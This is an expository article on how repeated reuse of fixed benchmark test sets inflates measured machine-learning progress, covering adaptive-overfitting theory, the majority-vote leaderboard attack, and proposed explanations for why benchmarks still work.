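# How repeated reuse of a fixed benchmark archive inflates measured progress

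## What a fixed archive is and how reuse can raise a score

A machine learning benchmark is a shared test for computer models that learn from examples. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its parts as a prediction problem, a standard dataset with a training set and a test set, a scoring method, and a public ranking of results. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to name the handwritten digit in a small image, and the score is accuracy, the share of images a model labels correctly. Researchers work on the same data for years and judge a new method largely by whether it beats the best earlier score.

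This way of working took hold in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began judging the artificial intelligence projects it funded by their results on unseen data. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, quote a recollection that speech researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour. After thousands of such evaluations, a higher score may mean a better method, but it may also mean that the field has found methods that happen to suit those test items.

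### One look and many looks

Researchers fit a classifier, a model that assigns each item to a category, on the training set, which they may use however they like. They keep a second set of labelled examples, the test set or holdout, out of training and use it to estimate the classifier's population accuracy. This is the accuracy the classifier would have on unlimited fresh examples from the source that supplied the test set. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls accuracy on the given questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

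Suppose a classifier has a population accuracy of 80%. If the test items are random draws from the source, and nobody used them to build the classifier, it has an 80% chance of being right on each one. Its expected score on the whole set is therefore also 80%, which makes the score an unbiased estimate of population accuracy. Any single score can still be off by chance. The typical size of that error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the population accuracy and n is the number of test items. With 80% accuracy and 100 items, the standard error is 4 percentage points.

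According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, reading a test score this way is justified if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Repeated use of a test set threatens the data's independence from the model.

To see how, take 20 classifiers, all with a population accuracy of 80%, and score each on 100 test items. Every one of the 20 scores is unbiased. The highest score is not, because whoever picks it is picking the classifier with the best luck. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of k independent draws from a bell curve, in units of standard errors:

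(0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴

For k = 20 this is 1.87, and 1.87 times 4 points is about 7.5 points. So if the 20 scores are independent, the winner should score about 87.5% on the test set and 80% on new data.

Most of this excess comes from the first few classifiers tested. In a University of Washington table, the expected maximum is 0.56 standard errors for two draws and 1.54 for ten, which here means 2.3 and 6.2 points. With a hundred classifiers, it would still be only about 10 points. A larger test set shrinks the excess considerably. With 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 points, and the best of 20 classifiers scores only about 0.75 points too high.

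Assuming independent scores overstates the excess, since real classifiers tend to fail on the same hard items. If the scores of any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves to about 3.7 points, because only the luck that differs between classifiers affects which one scores highest. Real classifiers also differ in ability. When those differences are much larger than the standard error, the top score usually belongs to a model that really is better.

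Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on a current leaderboard, SWE-bench Verified, which ranked 173 AI systems on 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, re-ranked the systems on each sample, measured how far the winner's score there exceeded its score on the full set, and rescaled the result. They estimated that the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders was 0.9 points too high. The formula for 173 equally good and independent systems would have predicted about 5 points, but its assumptions don't hold here. Most of the systems scored well below the leaders, and chance affects systems that attempt the same tasks in similar ways. Xu and colleagues also find that the excess shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many.

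### When each choice builds on the last

Picking the best of 20 finished classifiers is a mild case of reuse. In adaptive reuse, researchers choose later models or methods based on earlier scores on the same test set. This can go on for many rounds, and the luck in each round carries over into the next.

Suppose a researcher has one classifier with a population accuracy of 80% and the same 100 test items. The researcher tries 20 versions of a component that affects the answers on only 20 of the items, and keeps the version with the highest score. All the versions have the same population accuracy, but the luckiest should get about 19 of the 20 items right, compared with an average of 16. The researcher then repeats this with four other components, each affecting a different 20 items, until the whole test set is covered. After these 100 evaluations, the expected score is about 95%, whereas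 the best of 100 independent classifiers would have reached only about 90%. Population accuracy is still 80%, so about 15 points of the score are adaptive overfitting, which is the part of a test score that exceeds population accuracy because of adaptive reuse.

The example assumes that all versions are equally good. In real research some versions are better, so choosing by test score selects for true improvements as well as luck. We cannot determine by arithmetic alone how much each has contributed to a given field's measured progress.

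Reusing an archive can raise scores even if nobody cheats. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) traces the problem to teams changing a model after seeing its holdout score, which makes the model depend on the holdout data. Duda and Hart had already described this in a 1973 textbook, quoted by Hardt and Recht, as "training on the testing data". A whole field can do it even if each person checks the holdout only once, because each group reads the published scores, starts from the best method so far and tries a single variant.

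### The UCR archive

Time series classification (TSC) is the task of assigning a label to an ordered sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat trace. Eamonn Keogh's laboratory at the University of California, Riverside, founded the UCR archive of TSC datasets in 2002. At the time, most papers in the field had tested their methods on a single artificial dataset that their authors had made themselves. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the archive began with 16 datasets and grew to 45, then to 85 in the summer of 2015 and 128 in the autumn of 2018. Each dataset has one fixed split into a training set and a test set. The curators wanted results to be exactly reproducible, so that if a second laboratory re-ran a simple method, a different result would indicate a mistake. At least a thousand papers have used the archive.

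The fixed split also makes it easy to tune on the test data, as Dau and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher can do this openly by stopping training when test accuracy peaks. Someone who already knows how the test data respond to smoothing can also do it almost without noticing, by picking a default that looks sensible. Choosing the best result inflates scores more when the test set is small. The smallest dataset, Beef, has 30 test items, so each item is worth 3.3 points, and the best of 20 independent classifiers with 80% population accuracy would score about 12 points too high. On StarLightCurves, which has 8,236 test items, the same choice would add about 0.8 points.

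A method's average over the archive is much steadier than its score on any one dataset. With 128 datasets of 100 test items each, and chance errors that are independent across datasets, the standard error of the average would be about 0.35 points, and the top average among 20 methods would be less than a point too high. A striking gain on a handful of datasets therefore deserves more suspicion than a similar gain across all 128.

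### Taking apart a drop on new data

The direct way to look for adaptive overfitting is a replication study: researchers rebuild a test set by the original procedure and score existing models on it. If the scores fall, reuse is only one of the possible causes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into separate terms. Write A(S) for a model's accuracy on the old test set and A(S′) for its accuracy on the new one. Write A(D) and A(D′) for its population accuracy on the sources behind the old and the new set. Then

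A(S) − A(S′) = (A(S) − A(D)) + (A(D) − A(D′)) + (A(D′) − A(S′))

Recht and colleagues use error rates instead of accuracies, which reverses the sign of every term and changes nothing else. The terms are:

- **A(S) − A(D), the adaptivity gap.** This is the excess of the old score over population accuracy. For a model that owed nothing to the old test set it would be ordinary luck; adaptive overfitting pushes it upward.
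- **A(D) − A(D′), the distribution gap.** The new items come from a slightly different source, perhaps because the people who checked the labels were a little more or less strict, and the model finds that source harder or easier.
- **A(D′) − A(S′), sampling error.** The new test set is itself a finite sample, and its items may happen to be hard or easy ones.

Suppose a model scores 90% on the old set and 84% on the new one. Its population accuracy might be 88% on the old source and 85% on the new source. The 6-point drop then consists of 2 points from the old score's excess over population accuracy, 3 from the change of source and 1 from bad luck in the new sample. Only the 2-point excess could be due to reuse, but the researcher can't separate it from the rest of the drop using the two scores alone.

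Sampling error is the easiest of the three terms to limit. For a new test set of 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues put the 95% margin at no more than one percentage point either way. The other two terms are hard to tell apart from a single model, because nobody can observe A(D) or A(D′) directly, so Recht and colleagues compare many models from different years. Later models come after more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so if adaptive overfitting caused the drop, they should lose more accuracy on new images than earlier models do. Recht and colleagues found large drops, but later models did not lose more than earlier ones.

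### Level, gain and ranking

The claim that a benchmark overstates progress is ambiguous, because reuse can distort a model's absolute score (the level), the improvement from one model to the next (the gain), or the order of the models (the ranking). An inflated level does not imply an inflated gain, as these invented cases show.

| Older model: population accuracy → test score | Newer model: population accuracy → test score | What the scores get wrong |
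|---|---|---|
| 80 → 85 | 84 → 89 | The level only; the gain of 4 points is real |
| 80 → 81 | 84 → 89 | The level and the gain, which reads 8 points when it is 4 |
| 84 → 84 | 82 → 86 | The ranking too; the newer model is worse |

Which error matters depends on how the score is used. A hospital deciding whether a heartbeat classifier is good enough needs the level of the score to be accurate. A researcher who only has to choose between two methods can tolerate an error in the level if the ranking is right.

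The 20 equal classifiers show all of these distortions. The winner's score is 7.5 points too high. The winner also appears to improve by 7.5 points on an older method that has the same 80% population accuracy and got an average score, though the true gain is zero. The ranking is pure noise, even though the expected gap between the top and bottom scores is about 15 points.

Gains on SWE-bench Verified are small enough for this to matter. Xu and colleagues count 13 rises in the top score during 2025, with a median of 0.8 points. They think the current leaders' scores are 0.9 points too high, and 7 of the 13 rises were smaller than that. Rises this small are weak evidence of a better system, but they could still be real, because the previous leader's score benefited from some of the same luck, and part of it cancels in the difference between the two scores.

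Publishing only the best of many variants can also change rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard that rates chatbots by comparing them in matches. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates a developer that privately tests 20 variants of a model and publishes only the best, which raises the maximum Arena score it finds by about 50 points. In another simulation, a model family with a lower average score overtakes a better one in the same way. Some of this advantage is legitimate if the variants really differ in quality, but the part that comes from a lucky set of matches is another case of the best-of-20 effect.

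### Contamination, and three views of reuse

Contamination also raises scores, but it occurs when test items or their answers reach a model through its training data or during the test itself. Adaptive reuse can raise scores even if the model never trains on a test item, because people use the test scores to decide which models to keep. This requires repeated evaluations, while contamination can inflate even the first score, for example if a language model's training text included a web page with the questions and answers.

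These problems need different remedies. Keeping the items secret helps keep them out of training data, but people can still choose models by their scores, and Xu and colleagues note that the winner's excess persists on private benchmarks. Limiting the number of evaluations slows adaptive reuse but doesn't help if a model has already memorised the answers.

Researchers disagree about how much damage reuse does in practice. Some argue that it creates false progress, because when a field keeps choosing methods by their scores on the same items, those scores rise faster than population accuracy. Others argue that benchmarks remain useful despite reuse because, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, model rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well even though absolute scores do not. Swelam, Küken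 and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* that the UCR archive measures the wrong thing, since many of its tasks do not correspond to any real prediction problem.

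## The case that reuse creates false progress

The mathematical theory behind the claim that reuse creates false progress is called adaptive data analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began this work in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), which studies how many questions a researcher can answer from one sample when each question may depend on earlier answers. On a benchmark, a question is a classifier submitted for scoring, and the answer is its accuracy on the test set. A modest test set can accurately score an enormous number of classifiers if researchers choose them all in advance, but if they use earlier scores to choose later classifiers, scores can climb for years while population accuracy stays the same.

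### The guarantee for models chosen in advance

Suppose researchers settle on k classifiers before any of them sees a test score. For a single classifier and a test set of n items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading score: the probability that the score misses population accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. So the probability that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

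2k exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(40k)/(2n)) that covers all k scores at once. With 10,000 test items, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one classifier, 2.2 for 500 and 3.0 for a million. For a fixed n, the margin grows only as roughly the square root of log k, so a field that chose its models in advance could use one test set almost indefinitely.

### The step that fails

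Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent draws. For a classifier chosen in advance, each right or wrong answer on the test set is such a draw, because the test items come at random from the source. If a researcher chooses a fifth classifier after seeing the scores of the first four, the choice depends on which items are in the test set, because those scores do. The fifth classifier's answers on those items are then no longer independent draws that average out to its population accuracy.

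The bound for a single classifier, 2 exp(−2ε²n), fails, and so does the sum of these bounds, although the union bound still holds because it applies to any events. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows where the gap is. The guarantee holds for any fixed list of earlier results if the data are independent of that list, but in practice the researcher works from a list that the same data produced.

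In an extreme case, a researcher submits arbitrary answers to a test with 100 yes-or-no items, then changes one answer at a time, keeping the change if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. After 101 submissions, the researcher knows all 100 answers and can get a perfect score. That score is not evidence of high accuracy on the wider population, because the researcher worked out the answers from the test's own scores. It would have been strong evidence if the researcher had chosen the same classifier before submitting anything.

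The proof can be repaired, but the repaired guarantee is very weak. If the researcher follows a fixed rule, each new classifier depends only on the scores so far, and each score can take only n + 1 values. Fewer than (n + 1)ᵏ classifiers could therefore come up, and the union bound can cover all of them because the rule determines them before any scoring. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) uses a counting argument of this kind. Counting this way replaces the ln k in the margin with roughly k ln n. For 10,000 items and 500 submissions, the margin grows from 2.2 points to 48, which rules out almost nothing on a yes-or-no problem.

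### A high score from random guesses

A guarantee that weak might just mean that the proof is crude. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that the danger is real by describing an attack that turns random guesses into a high score. They had in mind competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where entrants submit lists of predicted labels and see a public score for each. The attacker knows nothing about the problem. In a slightly stronger version than the one they published, the attack on n yes-or-no items goes like this:

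1. Submit k labellings, each of which answers every item by a coin flip, and note their scores.
2. If a labelling scored below half, reverse all its answers.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the k labellings, and submit the result.

After step 2, every labelling is slightly better than chance on the test set. To see by how much, let D be the number of right answers in a random labelling minus the number of wrong ones. D has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √n, and for large n it closely follows a bell curve. Reversing the labellings with a negative D replaces D with its absolute value, which has a mean of √(2n/π). With 10,000 items this is about 80, or 5,040 right answers against 4,960 wrong ones. A labelling that has gone through step 2 is therefore right on any given test item with probability

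1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

which here is 50.4%.

The vote in step 3 adds up these tiny advantages. Take one test item, and count the votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one. Each labelling contributes +1 or −1, with a mean of √(2/(πn)) and a variance very close to 1. The labellings are independent of one another, so the total has a mean of k√(2/(πn)) and a standard deviation of √k. The majority is right whenever the total is positive. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives √(2k/(πn)), so the expected score of the majority vote is about

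Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

With 500 labellings of 10,000 items, the right answer gets 252 of the 500 votes on average, and that count typically varies by about 11 votes by chance. The average lead of four votes, 252 to 248, is enough to make the majority right on about 57% of the items. With 10,000 labellings instead of 500, the right answer averages 5,040 votes, the typical variation is 50, and the majority is right on about 79% of the items.

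None of this carries over to fresh data. In each labelling, the answers for items outside the test set are also coin flips, and the decision to reverse the labelling depended only on the test items. The majority vote is therefore right half the time on any other item.

The table compares the attack with keeping the best of k random labellings, again for 10,000 items. The second column gives Hoeffding's upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the best score among k coin-flipping classifiers chosen in advance.

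| Submissions (k) | Ceiling if chosen in advance | Expected best single labelling | Majority vote | Accuracy on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 500 | 52.2% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 52.4% | 51.7% | 63.9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Keeping the best of 10,000 labellings gains less than two points because it uses the luck of only one labelling, while the majority vote combines the luck of all of them. If a field published the majority-vote column as its record over a decade, that record would look like steady progress of more than 25 points, but both the level and the gain would be false.

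Blum and Hardt's version discards the labellings that scored below half, which leaves about half the votes and gives a score of about 55% after 500 submissions. Feldman and colleagues describe the version that reverses them instead as a vote with weights of plus or minus one. Blum and Hardt also simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission's public score was heavily inflated, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to chance.

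This attack is more worrying than the answer-by-answer search for two reasons. First, it takes a single adaptive step, since the attacker can prepare all k labellings in advance and only the final vote depends on the scores. Second, it works even when scores are rounded. Blum and Hardt prove that it still works when the published scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent the attack.

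### How fast the bias can grow

When k is small compared with n, the attack gains about √(k/n)/π, so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the false gain. More generally, k adaptive queries can create a bias of order √(k/n), whereas k queries chosen in advance would produce an error of order √((log k)/n).

Dwork and colleagues get the same result without majority votes over coin flips. In their example, an analyst has n samples of d measurements that are pure noise. The analyst checks whether each measurement averages above or below zero in the sample, then adds the measurements together, flipping the sign of those that averaged below zero. The combined measure should average zero, but on the sample it averages √(2d/(πn)), the same expression as in the attack with d in place of k.

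The counting argument shows that √(k/n) is close to the worst case while k is well below n, since the repaired margin is larger only by a logarithmic factor. With more submissions, the worst case is more severe. An attacker who can choose the answer to each test item can work out every label on a yes-or-no test with on the order of n/log n submissions, which for large tests is fewer than the number of items. Feldman and colleagues trace this result to Erdős and Rényi in 1963.

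The same results can be expressed as required sample sizes. Suppose the organisers of a benchmark want every score to be within one percentage point of population accuracy. If the classifiers are chosen in advance, Hoeffding's bound guarantees this with 95% confidence using about 53,000 test items for 1,000 classifiers, or about 76,000 items for 100,000 classifiers. Limiting the majority-vote attack to a one-point gain would take about a million items for 1,000 submissions and about 100 million items for 100,000 submissions. *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gives the requirement for plain test scores as n ≥ k/α², where n is the number of test items, k is the number of submissions and α is the error the organisers will tolerate.

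That requirement grows linearly with k, as does the amount of data needed to give every submission a fresh test set. In the worst case, then, reusing a test set and reporting plain scores saves almost no data. Organisers can reduce the required sample to the order of √k by adding carefully chosen noise to the scores. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) shows that no computationally efficient method can give answers accurate to within 0.1 with fewer than about √k samples, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography also assumes they exist.

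### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians encountered the same problem long before machine learning benchmarks existed. In 1983 David Freedman simulated an analyst who tests which variables significantly predict an outcome, then fits a regression to those that pass, using the same data. None of the variables was related to the outcome, yet the final regression showed significant relationships. This result is now called Freedman's paradox.

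Google Research illustrates the problem with an example about blood pressure and hundreds of variables for the intake of different foods. Suppose there are 1,000 people and 200 foods, and that no food affects blood pressure or is correlated with another food. If an analyst tests each food against blood pressure at the usual 5% level, about ten will pass by chance. The analyst then regresses blood pressure on those ten and runs an F-test, the standard check on whether a group of variables predicts anything. The F statistic averages about 1 for ten noise variables chosen in advance, but it will typically be near 6 for ten that have already passed the first test, with a reported p-value well under one in a million.

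The F-test is calculated correctly, but it assumes that the ten variables were chosen before anyone looked at the data, and these ten were chosen because of the data. The majority-vote attack has the same structure, with random labellings in place of foods and the vote in place of the regression. In both cases, the first stage selects many weak chance correlations, the second combines them, and the analyst scores the combination on the same sample that produced them.

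### A whole field as one analyst

The theory also applies when groups across a field, rather than one person, make the k submissions, building on one another's published scores. Dwork and colleagues list open data as one cause of the problem, because many studies now depend on the same dataset and on one another. Papers that report no improvement are harder to publish, so weak results drop out, much as low-scoring labellings do in the attack.

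The last step of the attack, combining models by weighted vote, is also ordinary practice. Feldman and colleagues note that the resulting classifier is close to what boosting and other common ways of combining models produce. Boosting, which builds an accurate classifier out of many weak ones, is legitimate and useful when applied to training data. The problem arises when researchers use test scores to choose which models to combine.

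*train test split* (2025) simulates the publication process on artificial data. Researchers take turns trying a new model configuration and publish when they beat the best result so far. After 24 configurations, the best published model scored 93% on the shared test set but 91% on 10,000 newly generated items. This two-point gap arose even though the configurations came from a simple sweep and nobody used earlier scores to design them.

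Dwork and colleagues point out that correcting for many tests is easy when the full set of tested models is known and independent of the holdout. A single analyst can at least count the models tested, but a research field meets neither condition. The number k in the formulas includes every unpublished trial, every setting tuned against the test set and every decision about when to stop training, and readers cannot reconstruct it from the published papers.

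For the smallest test sets, the published papers alone are enough to make the guarantee useless. At least a thousand papers have used the UCR archive, and its Beef dataset has 30 test items. If each paper contributed one score on Beef, k/n would be above 30, and the adaptive bound would not rule out any score. Cheating on a public archive does not require the attack, because the test labels come with the data. The formulas are relevant to honest researchers, who never look at the labels but do respond to the scores.

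### From the worst case to ordinary research

These theorems show that some sequence of submissions produces a large false gain, and that no general guarantee can rule it out. They don't show that researchers submit anything like that sequence, and the attack depends on conditions that ordinary research rarely meets.

The attacker's labellings are independent coin flips, so each one adds new luck to the vote. Real models tend to fail on the same items, so they add much less independent luck. They also already classify most items correctly. Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of items that remain hard to classify. Suppose a good classifier reliably gets 8,000 of the 10,000 items right and can only guess at the other 2,000. The attack can then exploit only those 2,000, and 500 submissions raise the overall score by about 3.1 points, compared with 7.1 when every item is a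 coin flip.

The proofs that no efficient scoring method can answer more than about n² adaptive queries assume an even less realistic adversary. According to Dwork and colleagues, this adversary knows the true distribution of the data, and a researcher who knew that would not need a benchmark.

The theory still rules out a common defence of benchmark results, which is to cite Hoeffding's inequality to show that a two-point gain on a test set of 10,000 items is real. That argument fails if earlier scores on the same items shaped the method. The gain may well be real, but showing this requires other evidence, such as new data or knowledge of how the researchers made their choices.

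Kaggle competitions rank entrants on a reused test set while they are running and on an untouched one at the end. Dwork and colleagues called the differences between the two "clear evidence" of overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later made that comparison systematically across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

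## The case that benchmarks survive reuse

Moritz Hardt, who devised the coin-flip attack with Avrim Blum, is also a leading defender of benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he recalls that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use. Given the theory, he writes, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* examines why. It appeared online in 2025, and Princeton University Press scheduled the print edition for October 2026.

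Hardt, Benjamin Recht and others argue that worst-case overfitting rarely happens in practice. They point to the Kaggle results, and to replication studies in which most gains carried over to newly collected test sets. Hardt adds that benchmarks should be judged by the rankings they produce, because absolute scores differ even between similar datasets.

His examples come from image classification. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it the same size as ImageNet but as different as possible in every other way. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked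 in the same order as on ImageNet.

The ImageNot result is good evidence against the worst case, in which a design wins on ImageNet only by suiting its particular test images, because such a design would have no advantage on ImageNot. But the result concerns well-known designs and gives little evidence about close competitors. Blum and Hardt compared the top ten entries in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using 8,400 items not used in the public ranking. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the eighth- and ninth-place entries differed significantly from the first-place entry.

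The worst-case theorems are still correct, so something about ordinary research must keep it away from the worst case. Researchers have proposed four explanations, each of which combines a theorem with a less well-established claim about how people do research.

### Responding only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm called the Ladder for running competition leaderboards. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

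1. The organiser fixes a step size η, for example two percentage points, and starts with a best score of zero.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser computes its accuracy on the test set.
3. If that accuracy beats the best score by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best score.
4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best score again, so the entrant learns only that the submission did not clear the bar.

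Blum and Hardt proved that the published score stays close to the population accuracy of the best classifier submitted so far. For a suitable η, the error after k submissions on n items is, with high probability, at most of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

This bound holds however entrants use the feedback. It depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm, whereas the error of ordinary scores can grow as √(k/n), where n is the size of the test set.

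The proof counts possible score histories, as the repaired guarantee for ordinary scores does, but the Ladder allows far fewer of them. The published score can rise only about 1/η times before it reaches 100%, so a list of which submissions raised it, and to what value, captures the whole history. A larger step η leaves fewer possible histories but makes the score coarser, and the cube root comes from balancing these two effects.

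The guarantee is still loose at realistic sizes. For 10,000 items and the best choice of step, the counting argument gives a margin of about 16 points after 500 submissions and 19 after a million. The margin grows slowly, but it is too wide to confirm a two-point gain. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness, which improves the rate at which the margin shrinks with the number of items n, from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). No method can guarantee a margin smaller than about √((log k)/n) for k classifiers, even when researchers choose them all in advance.

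The Ladder did much better in simulation than its guarantee suggests. Blum and Hardt ran an adapted coin-flip attack against a version that sets the step automatically, so that a new best must beat the previous one by one standard error of the difference between the two classifiers. With 4,000 public labels, the final score was inflated by no more than expected from the luckiest of k random labellings. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so only about log k labellings set a record, and the majority vote has few lucky labellings to combine.

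Blum and Hardt suggest that this may explain why ordinary reuse does so little harm. Analysts who use the holdout only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. In the earlier example of a researcher tuning five components on 100 test items, each round added about three points by chance. A researcher who ignored gains below four points, the standard error of a score on that test, would have rejected most of them.

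That researchers behave this way is a conjecture. Blum and Hardt re-ran 1,785 real Kaggle submissions through the Ladder and got nearly the same leaderboard, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent. Some evidence suggests that researchers do not behave this way. On SWE-bench Verified, the median rise in the top score was less than half of a leading score's standard error, which is about 1.8 points, so developers evidently publish improvements that a cautious Ladder would ignore. The argument also assumes that there is one score to beat, which is often untrue for language models.

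### Similar models share the same luck

A second explanation is based on the tendency of different models to fail on the same items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on the same image. Across all 2,145 pairs of the 66 models tested, the average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

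To see why this limits overfitting, suppose two models have the same true accuracy and agree on 95% of test items. If the first model's test score equals its true accuracy, the second model's score can be off only because of the 5% of items on which they differ. On 10,000 items, its typical error is about 0.22 points, compared with 0.4 points for an unrelated model with 80% accuracy.

Mania and colleagues turned this into a bound for k models chosen in advance. Let N be the size of a set of representative models. Each of the k models must agree, on at least a share s of items, with one representative that is no more accurate than it and another that is no less accurate. The probability that any test score is off by more than ε is then at most

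2N exp(−nε²/2) + 2k exp(−(nε/4) ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − s))))

The first term depends on the number of representatives, not the number of models. The second depends on the total number of models, but it shrinks as s approaches 1.

For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that up to about 257,000 models will all score within one percentage point of their population accuracy. Mania and colleagues raised that number about fourfold by using the measured similarity between models and a sharper numerical calculation. They reached 100 million by assuming that every model gets a shared set of easy images right and that the models err independently on the rest. Real models also make similar mistakes on the harder images, so the true number is probably higher.

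Similarity between models also helps explain why rankings are more stable than scores, since luck that two models share cancels out when they are compared. For two models with 80% accuracy on 10,000 items, the standard error of the difference is 0.57 percentage points if their errors are independent and 0.39 points if they are both right or both wrong on 85% of items.

These figures apply to models chosen in advance. Under adaptive reuse, a guarantee has to cover every model that researchers might have built if the scores had been different. With exact scores on 50,000 images, the number of such models could pass 100 million by the third submission. If researchers learned only whether each model beat the best so far, reaching that number would take about 26 submissions. The two explanations therefore reinforce each other, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several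 explanations.

They also prove that similarity could roughly square the number of safe adaptive submissions if a small enough set of representatives covers all those hypothetical models. Nobody has checked this condition for a real research field. The closest evidence comes from an automated, adaptive search for network designs on CIFAR-10. The 20 designs it rated highest agreed on 97.6% of items on average, but these are models the search actually tried, not hypothetical ones. It is therefore plausible, but not yet shown, that the well-established similarity of image classifiers prevents adaptive overfitting.

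### More classes leave less luck to collect

The coin-flip attack collects small chance deviations in score, and these are smaller when a problem has more classes. With 50,000 yes-or-no items, the score of a random labelling typically varies by 0.22 points around 50%. With the same number of items and 1,000 equally likely classes, it varies by 0.014 points around 0.1%.

Feldman and colleagues proved a bound for m classes by combining this fact with the counting argument. Suppose an attacker starts with no knowledge of the labels and makes k submissions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final test accuracy exceeds the chance level of 1/m by less than

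2 max{√(b/(mn)), b/n}, where b = k ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)

Without the constants and logarithms, this is the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n. The first term is larger when k is below about n/m. In that range, the number of submissions needed for a given false gain grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, which is surprising because naming one of m classes takes only log m bits.

ImageNet passed that range long ago, since n/m is only 50 and researchers have published hundreds of results on it. Beyond that range, an attacker gains roughly one test item per submission. After 500 submissions, the gain is roughly 1% (k/n), compared with 10% (√(k/n)) for a yes-or-no test of the same size, so the protection is still substantial.

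*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) presents an efficient attack that reaches the bound up to logarithmic factors. Its simplest version uses one submission that labels every item as class 1. If the score is at least 1/m, the attacker keeps those labels, and otherwise switches every item to class 2. With more submissions, the attacker splits the items into groups and does something similar in each. Because this attack exists, no one can prove a much stronger guarantee from the number of classes alone.

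The bound assumes an attacker with no prior knowledge, but researchers start with good models. Feldman and colleagues simulated a better-informed attack on ImageNet, using a model with about 75% accuracy. The attacker considered only the model's two most likely classes for each image, which turned the problem back into something like a yes-or-no test. Their best attack overfitted by about 3% after 5,000 submissions. They think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do anything so sophisticated by accident. The mathematics of this explanation is settled, but it cannot explain why benchmarks with only two classes survive reuse.

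### Successful methods have short descriptions

The fourth explanation, from Arora and Zhang's *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), is that a model with a short description can depend only a little on the test items. Arora and Zhang propose measuring how much information it takes to describe the model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from reuse of the test set. This description is often short, even after thousands of trials, because the winning method combines a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate.

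The reasoning is again a union bound. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply it to descriptions written in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. If a description has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size V, there are at most V^(B+1) possible descriptions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model built from such a description has a test score within

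√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

of its population accuracy. The builder must have no other access to the test data.

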